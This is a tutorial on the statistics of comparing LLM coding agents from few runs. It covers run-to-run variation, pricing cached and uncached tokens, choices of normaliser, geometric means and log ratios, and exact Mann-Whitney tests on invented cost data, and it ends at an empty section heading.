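# Comparing LLM agents from a few runs: Mann-Whitney tests, standard errors and pooling costs across tasks

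## What a comparison of two agents measures and why runs differ

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop. It issues a command, such as a file search or a code edit, reads the result and issues the next command, until it finishes or hits a limit. A program called the scaffold, or harness, supplies the instructions and tools and runs the loop. A comparison of two agents therefore compares two systems, each a model together with its scaffold. Researchers do this to learn whether a new scaffold, prompt or model solves more tasks, or solves the same tasks for less money. One attempt can cost several dollars, so they often run only three to five per task, which is few enough for chance to affect the results substantially.

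An invented experiment illustrates the remaining terms. System A is an existing coding agent, and System B uses the same model with a new scaffold that should save money. Each system attempts four *tasks*, or single benchmark problems, three times each. A *run* is one complete attempt, so the experiment has 24 runs. A *cell* is all the runs of one system on one task with one model, so there are eight cells. *Cost* is the amount of a resource that a run consumes, and lower is better. Here it is measured in US dollars, but it could also be measured in minutes or in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

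| Task | System A, three runs | A's mean | System B, three runs | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a setting | 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Fix a failing test | 0.70, 1.00, 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Add a feature | 1.50, 2.00, 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.60, 2.10, 2.90 | 2.20 |
| Repair a build | 4.00, 5.00, 9.00 | 6.00 | 3.00, 4.50, 6.00 | 4.50 |

B has the lower mean on three tasks and the higher mean on one. But nobody cares about these 24 bills as such. The quantity of interest is what each system would cost on average if the runs went on indefinitely, and three bills per cell give only a rough estimate of it. How rough depends on how far the runs scatter, which the standard deviation measures. For $n$ costs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean and the standard deviation are

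$$\bar{x} = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(x_1-\bar{x})^2 + \dots + (x_n-\bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

System A's three runs on the build task cost $2 less, $1 less and $3 more than their mean of $6. The squares of these differences add up to 14. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of runs, gives 7, and the square root of 7 gives a standard deviation of about $2.65. On the setting task, the system's standard deviation is 4 cents.

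The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the systems do not really differ and that B's lead is due to luck. Under that assumption, each task is like a coin toss, with either system equally likely to have the lower mean. B had the lower mean on three of the four tasks, and the chance of three or more heads in four tosses is 5 in 16, or 0.31. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the systems do not differ. Luck would produce a lead like B's nearly a third of the time, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. The p-value is not the probability that the systems are equal, although people often read it that way. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

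Two systems can differ even when the evidence for a difference is weak. Suppose B really is cheaper and wins any given task four times out of five. A researcher who announces a difference only when B wins all four tasks will announce it in 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of such experiments and miss it in the other 59 percent. The probability that a procedure detects a real difference of a stated size is called its *power*.

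### The common analysis in four steps

Counting wins throws away most of the data, since a saving of 4 cents counts as much as a saving of 1.50 dollars. A common analysis tries to get more out of the same runs:

1. Normalise. Divide each cost by a reference cost for the same task and model, usually the baseline system's mean. B's runs on the build task become 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00.
2. Pool. Put each system's normalised costs into one pile, whatever task or model they came from. That gives twelve numbers for A and twelve for B.
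3. Apply a one-sided Mann-Whitney test. This test sets every number in one pile against every number in the other and counts how often B's is lower. "One-sided" means that only a result in B's favour can count as evidence. B is lower in 93 of the 144 pairs, with ties counting half, and the usual bell-curve approximation puts the p-value at about 0.12.
4. Plot each system's mean with error bars of one standard error of the mean (SEM), which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. The plot shows 1.00 ± 0.08 for A and 0.87 ± 0.08 for B.

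This recipe is a composite of several agent papers, and most of them do something different, often something better, at the other steps.

The normalisation comes from *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of a planning method for coding agents, which divides each method's mean token count by the plain agent's on the same tasks. A ratio of 0.45 means the method used 45 percent as many tokens. The ratio is easy to read, but averaging it across tasks doesn't give the saving in money. In the invented experiment, B's average normalised cost is 13 percent below A's, while its total bill for one average run of each task is 17 percent lower (7.70 dollars against 9.24). The reference is also an average of three noisy runs, so a single run by A that happens to cost 9 dollars raises it and makes every B run on the build task look better.

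*u3lib* (2026) presents a physics software library and tests whether written guidance about the field saves an agent tokens. It pools ten runs with the guidance and ten without, on each of three tasks, into one comparison of 30 runs against 30. Mean consumption fell from about 550,000 tokens to 307,000 with the guidance, with a p-value of 0.00000006. The saving may well be real, but the p-value is calculated as if the 30 runs in each group were independent, when they are ten repeats of each of three tasks. Other papers handle repeated runs differently. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) has a typical small design, 40 tasks with three runs per condition, and uses the task as the unit of analysis. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages the three runs in each cell before making any comparison, on the grounds that pooling confuses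 differences between tasks with noise between runs. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) calculates a cost ratio within each task and then combines the ratios.

The Mann-Whitney test appears in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), but there it compares a single cell with its baseline, and the p-value comes from an exact count instead of a normal approximation. The choice of a one-sided test comes from *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), which applies such tests to counts of successes and pools some of them over four models. The Mann-Whitney test measures how often one agent's runs are cheaper than the other's, so it may not answer a question about average cost. A one-sided p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data.

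*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws error bars one standard error of the mean (SEM) on either side of the mean. Readers may mistake such a bar for the spread of the runs, or for a range that very probably contains the true mean.

### How much identical runs differ

Comparing agents requires statistics because the same agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. The largest measurement of this variation in coding agents comes from KTH in Stockholm. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub, with automated tests that decide whether the agent's fix works. They ran the whole benchmark ten times under each of twelve configurations, which combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of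 60,000 runs. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each next token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one.

Published scores usually come from a single pass through a benchmark. Across the ten passes of each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the tasks, depending on the pass. A two-point improvement based on one pass per agent may therefore be due to chance.

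Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, which hide most of the variation between runs on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved an average of 34.4 percent of the tasks per attempt in the same scaffold. It solves an estimated 52.9 percent of them at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent all five times.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not fix this. Devstral-2 had the widest range in the study, 60.6 to 66.6 percent, even though it ran at temperature 0. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a busy server changes the order along with the batch of requests it is processing. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that change can determine which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the difference grows. For DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold,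 Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically diverged at the 5th token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, both very early in a run.

In one of their examples, an agent ran twice at temperature 0 on an issue in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then it planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

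Scores vary much more between runs on some tasks than on others. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 benchmark tasks, the score changed on 18 percent of them for one model and on 46 percent for another. On a set of 87 tasks, the less stable model's score changed on only about a quarter, so the rate depends considerably on which tasks are repeated. The score on a typical task hardly changed, while scores on the unstable tasks varied widely. These changes nearly cancelled when averaged over all tasks, so a stable total score is weak evidence that the score on any one task is stable.

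A team that runs an agent on its own job sees all of that instability. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on one job, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the resulting program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The median pairing's standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' means. When they compared two agents on the same model by averages of three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of the possible draws, where 50 percent would be no better than chance.

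These results all concern success or quality, but cost also varies between runs. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured this variation by running each of 15 models five times per task, on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. To measure *resource consistency*, they divide the standard deviation by the mean for each resource, such as money or time, and average these ratios. They then convert the average into a score that is 1 when all runs use the same amounts and falls towards 0 as the amounts vary more. On cost alone, system A in the invented experiment would score about 0.85 on the setting task and 0.64 on the build task.

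In the real data, token and compute use varied strongly between runs, especially on GAIA, and for most models it was less predictable on harder tasks. This makes costs harder to compare, since the hard tasks tend to account for most of the spending.

Cost differences between systems can be much larger than differences in success. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13 percent of outcomes in both cases, according to Dickson (2026) in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*. The cost differences between harnesses ranged from under 10 percent to a factor of three or four, depending on the model. A handful of runs is often enough to detect a threefold difference, but usually not a 10 percent one.

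### Chance variation and differences of setup

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes the variation between runs to sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure. When these affect both systems at random, their effects average out over many runs. But if conditions consistently differ between the two systems, more runs will not remove the resulting bias from the comparison.

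Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The experiment used six resource settings, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). The score was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the tightest (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

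Runs differ partly because of how machines enforce memory limits. Each task comes with a specified amount of memory, and if the machine enforces that limit strictly, a momentary spike above it ends the run. When Anthropic allowed up to three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of runs, while the change in score stayed within the noise (p = 0.40). Beyond that point, extra resources also let agents solve tasks they could not solve before, so the test is in effect easier on a larger machine.

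Suppose that system B in the invented experiment ran on a machine with too few resources, where crashes and repeated work added 20 percent to the cost of every run. Increasing the number of runs per task from three to three hundred would make the estimate of this inflated cost much more precise and produce a tiny p-value, but it would not remove the inflation.

Some causes of variation can either average out or bias the comparison, depending on when the runs take place. Anthropic advises running a public benchmark at several times and on several days, so that changes in server load average out. In a comparison, this works only if both systems run on the same days. If A runs on Monday and B on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight becomes part of the difference between them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had this problem when they compared a larger model with a smaller one, because they ran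 the two sets a day apart on a hosted service that could have changed in between. Their main evidence against this explanation was an earlier batch in which both models ran over the same hours and the gain was similar (0.0075 against 0.0091). They call a change in the service unlikely to explain the result but do not rule it out.

Setup differences are best removed before the runs start. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they need, then choosing limits that no longer affect the score. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Timeouts and errors fell compared with version 3.0, though Claude Sonnet 5's running time still varied widely.

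## Measuring cost and putting it on a common scale

Each time an agent calls its model, the scaffold sends the whole conversation so far, so a run of 40 calls sends the opening instructions 40 times. Providers cache text they have already processed and charge much less when it is sent again. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives these prices per million tokens: $5 for new input, $6.25 for new input written to a five-minute cache, $0.50 for input read from the cache and $25 for output. A plain count of tokens used therefore adds together tokens whose prices differ by up to a factor of 50.

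Pricing a run therefore takes a record of each call. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when an agent should consult a stronger model, separates four kinds of token:

$$\text{cost of a call} = p_{\text{fresh}}\, f + p_{\text{cached}}\, k + p_{\text{output}}\,(o + r)$$

Here $f$ is fresh input, $k$ is cached input, $o$ is ordinary output and $r$ is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The logged prompt size includes $k$, so $f$ is the prompt size minus $k$. Some providers include reasoning in the output count and others don't. Where it is included, adding it again would overstate the bill.

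Suppose a run on Opus 4.7 reads 950,000 input tokens from the cache, adds 50,000 new ones to it, and generates 20,000 output tokens. The cached input costs $0.48, the new input $0.31 and the output $0.50, for a total of $1.29. Without the caching discount, the same run would cost $5.50. Output is 2 percent of the tokens and 39 percent of the bill. Real runs look similar. In 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens and 51.1 percent of the dollars.

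A system's cost should include the agent's main model and any subagents, advisors, controller that steers the agent, and tools with their own fees. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) adds third-party charges to the token bill for this reason. The cost should exclude models that are part of the test itself. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, for example, a second model plays the customer, and *Ask Your Advisor* recorded that model's cost separately, at $48.26 for 24,826 calls.

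Prices should be reported with a date because they can change. Of the 14 list prices in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), eight had conditions, such as an introductory rate about to expire or a surcharge on prompts above 200,000 tokens. That study used the amounts billed. If researchers publish the count for each kind of token and a dated price list, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

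Evaluations should report one-time costs, such as the model calls spent on tuning a prompt, separately from the cost per run. In *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a tuned question-answering agent became cheaper overall than the standard version only after about 1,350 tasks.

### Dollars, tokens and time can disagree

*SaltBench* (2026) reports dollars and running time but does not compare tokens across models, because each vendor counts tokens in its own categories and charges its own rates. Price per token is also an unreliable guide to what an agent costs to run. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that, among four leading agents with known prices on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the cheapest per run used the most expensive model per token.

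Even with the same model, a harness that sends less fixed text with each call can use more tokens overall. Of the three harnesses Liu and Han compared, mini-SWE-agent sends the least fixed text, 800 tokens per call, while Claude Code sends 16,600. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104, its history grew with each step, and it ended up using the most tokens of the three.

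Running time includes waiting, which may use no tokens. A slow test suite or a busy server lengthens a run, while subagents working in parallel can shorten it but increase its dollar cost. Running time also depends on the installation. When Liu and Han served models on their own machines, each Claude Code step took about twice as long because of how its requests interacted with the server's cache. Dollars are the right measure for someone choosing which system to pay for. For scientific questions about agent design, token counts by kind may be better, since they do not change when a vendor cuts its prices.

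### Shorter instructions that saved nothing

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* tested whether shortening skills makes agents cheaper to run. A skill is a file of instructions for one type of task, and developers shorten skills to save tokens. The study compared ten conditions on 40 tasks, with three runs of each task per condition, for a total of 1,200 runs. Most conditions used the original skill or a shortened version of it. A program made one version by keeping a subset of the original sentences, language models wrote others, and one condition loaded only selected parts.

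The original skills averaged 4,550 tokens and the shortest versions 2,080, a cut of 54 percent. On the small model, GPT-5.4 mini, the original cost $0.0062 per task and every shortened version cost slightly more, from $0.0066 to $0.0075. Providers billed 95.0 percent of all input at the cached rate, so the deleted text was mostly billed at the lowest rate. The agent's own reading, commands and output made up most of the rest of the bill. Removing the skill raised the cost to $0.0078, although the number of tokens hardly changed. At uncached prices, runs with the original skill and runs with no skill cost almost the same, so the gap came from caching.

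The study gives no intervals for these cost differences, and the program-shortened skill was cheaper than the original on 22 tasks and more expensive on 18. A small saving is therefore possible, but nothing in the data suggests one close to 54 percent. The rewriting cost $5.40, as much as running all 40 tasks about 22 times with the original skill. It may also have reduced success, which fell from 42.5 percent to 29.2 percent with the worst rewrite, though that drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.080).

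Token counts would have misled a buyer far more about which model to choose. With the original skill, the large model, GPT-5.5, used fewer tokens per task than the small one (41,532 versus 47,529) but cost 6.5 times as much.

Text that changes what the agent does can affect cost much more than text that only adds length. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, added instructions not to reread code, regenerate similar scripts or repeat tests on unchanged code. Costs fell by 8 to 42 percent, even though the prompt was longer. In Smékal's experiment, cutting a detailed task description down to a bare user story raised the cost by 30 percent.

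### A leaderboard that counted some calls twice

Cost records can also be wrong. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against cost for many agents and publishes the logs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated HAL's costs from those logs. HAL's logging tool often recorded one model call as two nested entries, an outer one for the wrapper library and an inner one for the provider's client, with the same token counts in both. The cost calculation added up every entry, so it counted these calls twice.

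Reported token use was exactly double the actual use in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. The leaderboard listed one run of 50 airline tasks at $149.98, but it cost $74.99. Both figures are plausible, so nobody could have spotted the error from the total alone.

The doubling of costs depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it changed the order of agents on the cost axis. Dividing by a baseline's cost cancels the doubling if it affects both systems, but if it affects only one, the ratio is wrong by a factor of two. Liu recommends summing only the outermost entries, or counting each response identifier once, and printing the ratio of the raw sum to the corrected one. A ratio of exactly 2 indicates double counting. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a warning, but by 3 November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs.

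### Runs that fail

An agent that crashes after its second command costs very little, so averaging cost over all runs rewards early failure. Averaging over only the solved runs can make an agent look cheaper because it fails the hard tasks. Suppose two new invented systems, C and D, each attempt an easy and a hard task three times. Both always solve the easy task for $1. On the hard task, C always gives up after spending $2, while D always succeeds for $5.

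| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mean cost per attempt | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Mean cost of solved runs | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Total cost per solved run | $3.00 | $3.00 |

If only solved runs count, C appears to cost a third as much as D, although the two cost the same on the one task that both can solve. This happens because C can't solve the hard task, so that task counts only toward D's average. Comparing costs only on tasks that both systems solve avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to the easier tasks.

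Failed runs can also be expensive. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 coding tasks. All eight solved 230 of the tasks and all eight failed another 100, and they generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. The increase was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Excluding failures would understate Kimi-K2's token use, because it keeps using tokens long after a run has gone wrong.

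The last row of the table is an estimate of what Erol and colleagues call the *cost-of-pass*. If an attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $R$, a buyer who keeps trying needs $1/R$ attempts on average, so one solution costs

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

This assumes that attempts are independent and, in practice, that the buyer can recognise a correct solution. If a system never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. This makes the measure awkward for a single task with three runs: one success gives three times the cost of an attempt, two give one and a half times, and none gives infinity. Pooling the runs over tasks keeps the number finite, as in the table, but hides the fact that C cannot solve the hard task at any cost.

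Cost per solution is a useful measure when there are enough runs. Liu and Han ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash twice on each of 45 hard tasks in each harness. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solution, and OpenCode solved 36 of 90 at 1.36 yuan. Claude Code cost about 3.6 times as much as OpenCode per attempt but 3.15 times as much per solution, because it solved a few more attempts.

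The safest report gives the mean cost of all attempts alongside the success rate, with cost per solution as an extra. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues plotted both cost and accuracy and found that coding agents with similar accuracy differed in cost by almost two orders of magnitude. A single score that combines quality and cost needs an exchange rate between them, and the ranking may depend mostly on that rate. When Dong and colleagues varied it between 0.5 and 2 on one benchmark, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models swapped ranks.

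The rule for handling runs that end early should be set in advance. Liu and Han keep any run that hits a limit on steps, time or context, since stopping before the limit is part of the system's job, and exclude runs lost to infrastructure faults. A run with missing records has an unknown cost, which should not be recorded as zero.

### What to divide by

In Bai and colleagues' study of 500 tasks, the task that used the most tokens used about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. A plain average over such a set mostly reflects a few large tasks, so researchers divide each cost by a reference for the same task. The choice of reference changes the numbers. Here are the costs of systems A and B from the previous section, divided task by task and then averaged over the four tasks.

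| Denominator for each task | A's average | B's average | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean | 1.00 | 0.87 | −12.9% |
| A's median | 1.05 | 0.91 | −13.5% |
| A's cheapest run | 1.37 | 1.18 | −13.3% |
| Mean of both systems' runs | 1.07 | 0.93 | −13.8% |

The relative saving is similar in every row, but B's score ranges from 0.87 to 1.18. A reader who takes 1 to mean "as expensive as the baseline" would mistakenly conclude from the third row that B costs more.

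The baseline's mean cost is the easiest reference value to interpret, but one expensive run can shift it. The median resists such a run, although with three runs it is just the middle one. The cheapest run is a poor choice because the minimum tends to fall as runs are added, so collecting more baseline data tends to make every system look more expensive. The mean of both systems' runs favours neither, but adding a third system changes every system's score. Dong and colleagues recommend frozen, dated reference values for benchmark scores, and these work for costs too.

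### Ratios, geometric means and logarithms

Averaging cost ratios can make the non-baseline agent look more expensive, whichever agent is chosen as the baseline. Suppose agent B costs twice as much as agent A on one task and half as much on another. With A as the baseline, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B appears 25 percent more expensive. With B as the baseline, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A appears 25 percent more expensive.

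This happens because doubling a cost adds 1 to its ratio, while halving it subtracts only 0.5. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) proposed the geometric mean for normalised benchmark results. It is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ ratios. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, whichever system is the baseline.

Logarithms give the same result in a form that suits statistical tests. Suppose a scale $f$ should make successive changes add up: if B costs $x$ times as much as A, and a third system costs $y$ times as much as B, then

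$$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$$

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dong and colleagues use this argument to derive their benchmark score. Setting $x = y = 1$ gives $f(1) = 0$, so equal costs score zero. Setting $y = 1/x$ gives $f(1/x) = -f(x)$, so swapping the two systems only changes the sign.

For task $t$, with mean costs $a_t$ for A and $b_t$ for B, the log ratio and its average over $T$ tasks are

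$$d_t = \ln\frac{b_t}{a_t} = \ln b_t - \ln a_t, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_T}{T}$$

In the invented experiment the cost ratios are 0.833, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.75, and their logs are −0.182, −0.223, 0.095 and −0.288. The average is −0.149. To turn it back into a percentage, undo the logarithm:

$$100\,\bigl(e^{\bar{d}} - 1\bigr) = 100\,(0.861 - 1) \approx -13.9$$

B is 13.9 percent cheaper than A on the geometric average. Any of the four denominators in the table gives the same result, because each divides the costs of A and B by the same number, which cancels in the ratio. The log ratio is close to the percentage difference when the difference is small, but not when it is large. For example, a log ratio of −0.69 means a saving of 50 percent, not 69 percent.

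Taking logs also makes the spread between repeated runs about the same for cheap and expensive tasks in Smékal's data, because the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the mean cost. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 percent of the mean.

The order of averaging and taking logs affects the result. The calculation above averages the dollars within each cell and then takes logs. Taking the log of each run's cost before averaging gives less weight to expensive outliers, so A's central cost on the build task drops from $6.00 to $5.65 and B's from $4.50 to $4.33. This second method compares typical runs, but averaging the dollars first is better for someone worried about occasional huge bills.

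### The noise in the denominator

Dividing by a baseline mean treats that mean as known, but it is an estimate from a few runs. Suppose the baseline, A, has a true mean cost of $1.00, and the estimate is equally likely to be $0.80 or $1.20. A system whose true mean cost is also $1.00 then gets a ratio of 1.25 or 0.83. These ratios average 1.04 instead of 1, even though the estimate of A's cost is right on average.

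The general formula uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. Write the estimated mean of $n$ baseline runs as $\mu(1+e)$, where $\mu$ is the true mean and $e$ is the relative error. This error averages zero and has variance $\text{CV}^2/n$. For small errors, $1/(1+e)$ is about $1 - e + e^2$, so

$$E\left[\frac{1}{\mu(1+e)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{\text{CV}^2}{n}\right)$$

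With a CV of 0.5 and three baseline runs, the inflation is 0.25/3, or about 8 percent. With the CV of 0.3 in Smékal's data, it is 3 percent. Adding tasks does not remove the inflation, so an average over 500 tasks with three baseline runs each will be very precise but still too high.

The error also affects every run in the cell. If A's $9 run on the build task had cost $6, B's normalised costs there would have been 0.60, 0.90 and 1.20 instead of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. One baseline run shifts all three of B's observations together, so they are not independent.

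Unlike B's, A's normalised costs are divided by a mean that includes them, so they average exactly 1 in every cell. The "1.00 ± 0.08" for A in the plot from the previous section therefore puts an error bar on a number that cannot vary. With three runs per cell, A's values also cannot exceed 3, while B's have no upper limit. If B were an exact copy of A with a CV of 0.5, A's normalised costs would still average 1 but B's would average about 1.08, so a test on the pooled values would start with a small bias against B.

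Log ratios of cell means largely avoid this problem. If the two systems are identical and have the same number of runs, the errors in the numerator and denominator have the same distribution, so the log ratio averages zero. Another remedy is to use a separate batch of baseline runs only as the reference. Error in this batch still affects every cost in the task, but it multiplies A's and B's costs by the same factor. Comparisons within a single task don't need a denominator, since dividing both systems' costs by the same number doesn't change their order.

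### When the total matters more

The geometric mean gives a 10 percent saving the same weight on a 20-cent task as on a 6-dollar task. Smith (1988) objected to this in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replying to Fleming and Wallace about computer speed, and called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong". In one of Smith's examples, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 100 seconds. Their geometric means are equal, but the first computer takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the second takes 110. *Choosing the Right Mean* calculates that the two computers would take equally long only if the short program ran 100 times as often as the long one.

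Smith's rule is to add up first and normalise afterwards. For agents, that means multiplying each task's mean cost by how often such tasks come up in real use, summing the results, and then dividing B's total by A's. This is the right figure for a team that wants to know how switching from A to B will change its bill, provided those frequencies match its own work. A benchmark's mix of tasks is often arbitrary, in which case the total doesn't correspond to any real workload. Average log ratios suit a researcher who wants to know whether a new scaffold tends to save money across different kinds of task.

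The total also depends heavily on the noisiest data. Nearly all of B's 17 percent saving in the invented experiment, $1.50 of $1.54, comes from the build task. If A's $9 run had cost $6, the saving in the total would have fallen from 17 to 7 percent, and the geometric saving only from 14 to 10 percent.

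## Running a Mann-Whitney test on three to five runs

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the runs from cheapest to most expensive. A handful of runs on a single task have only a limited number of possible orders, so the p-value comes from counting them.

Take a new invented example, in which the baseline, System A, and a new System B each attempt the same task five times. The costs in dollars, sorted, are:

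| System | Cheapest | | | | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| B (new) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The test pairs every run of A with every run of B, giving 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which B costs more, with a tie counting one half. B's three cheapest runs cost less than every A run, so they add nothing to $U$. Its $1.02 run costs more than one A run and its $1.15 run costs more than two, so $U = 3$. If the systems did not differ, $U$ would average 12.5.

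Software usually gets to $U$ through ranks. Among all ten runs, B's have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 18. The lowest total that five runs can have is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and $U$ is the difference. For $n$ runs with rank sum $R$,

$$U = R - \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses the rank sum $R$ itself and gives the same p-value as the Mann-Whitney test, which is why the statistics language R names its Mann-Whitney function `wilcox.test`. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a different test, for paired measurements. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*, used both tests on agents in a virtual escape room. They compared successful runs with failed ones using the Mann-Whitney test, and stretches with and without sound inside the same run using the signed-rank test. The Mann-Whitney test is the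 right one for repeated runs of two agents on one task, because A's third run is not paired with B's third run.

### Counting the arrangements

From cheapest to most expensive, the ten runs belong to B B B A B A B A A A. If the systems do not differ and the runs are independent, the letters have nothing to do with the costs, and every arrangement of five As and five Bs is equally likely. There are

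$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 252$$

such arrangements. Only seven of them are at least as favourable to B as the observed one:

| Arrangement | $U$ |
|---|---|
| B B B B B A A A A A | 0 |
| B B B B A B A A A A | 1 |
| B B B A B B A A A A | 2 |
| B B B B A A B A A A | 2 |
| B B A B B B A A A A | 3 |
| B B B A B A B A A A (observed) | 3 |
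| B B B B A A A B A A | 3 |

The one-sided p-value is therefore 7/252, or 0.028. A two-sided test also counts the seven mirror images, in which A is cheaper by just as much, and gives 14/252, or 0.056. The difference in cost is significant at the 5 percent level only in the one-sided test.

For larger samples, a short recurrence replaces the list. Let $N(b, a, u)$ be the number of arrangements of $b$ runs of B and $a$ runs of A with $U = u$, and look at the most expensive run. If it is B's, it costs more than all $a$ of A's runs and adds $a$ to $U$. If it is A's, it adds nothing. Removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem:

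$$N(b, a, u) = N(b-1,\, a,\, u-a) + N(b,\, a-1,\, u)$$

When only one system has runs left, there is one arrangement, with $U = 0$. For five runs against five, the recurrence gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 arrangements with $U$ equal to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. Of the 252 possible arrangements, 12 have a $U$ of 4 or less and 19 have a $U$ of 5 or less, so the one-sided p-values for 4 and 5 are 0.048 and 0.075.

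With so few runs, a single run can decide whether the result is significant. If B's $0.90 run had cost $1.11, it would have been more expensive than two of A's runs, $U$ would have risen to 5, and the result would no longer be significant.

### The size of the difference

The p-value depends on both the number of runs and the difference between the systems, so a report should also give a measure of the difference itself. B was cheaper in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the estimated probability that a new run of B would cost less than a new run of A is 0.88.

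Many papers report *Cliff's delta* instead, which is the share of pairs in which one system is ahead minus the share in which it is behind. Here it is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Its range is from −1 to 1, with 0 when neither system has an advantage. If $s$ is the share of pairs in B's favour, with ties counting half, the two measures are related by

$$\delta = 2s - 1$$

The sign depends on which system the researcher puts first and on whether lower values are better, so papers need to state both. The 25 pairs come from only ten runs, so they are not 25 independent observations. Treating 22 out of 25 as 22 heads in 25 coin tosses would give a p-value below 0.0001, which is hundreds of times too small.

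### The smallest attainable p-value

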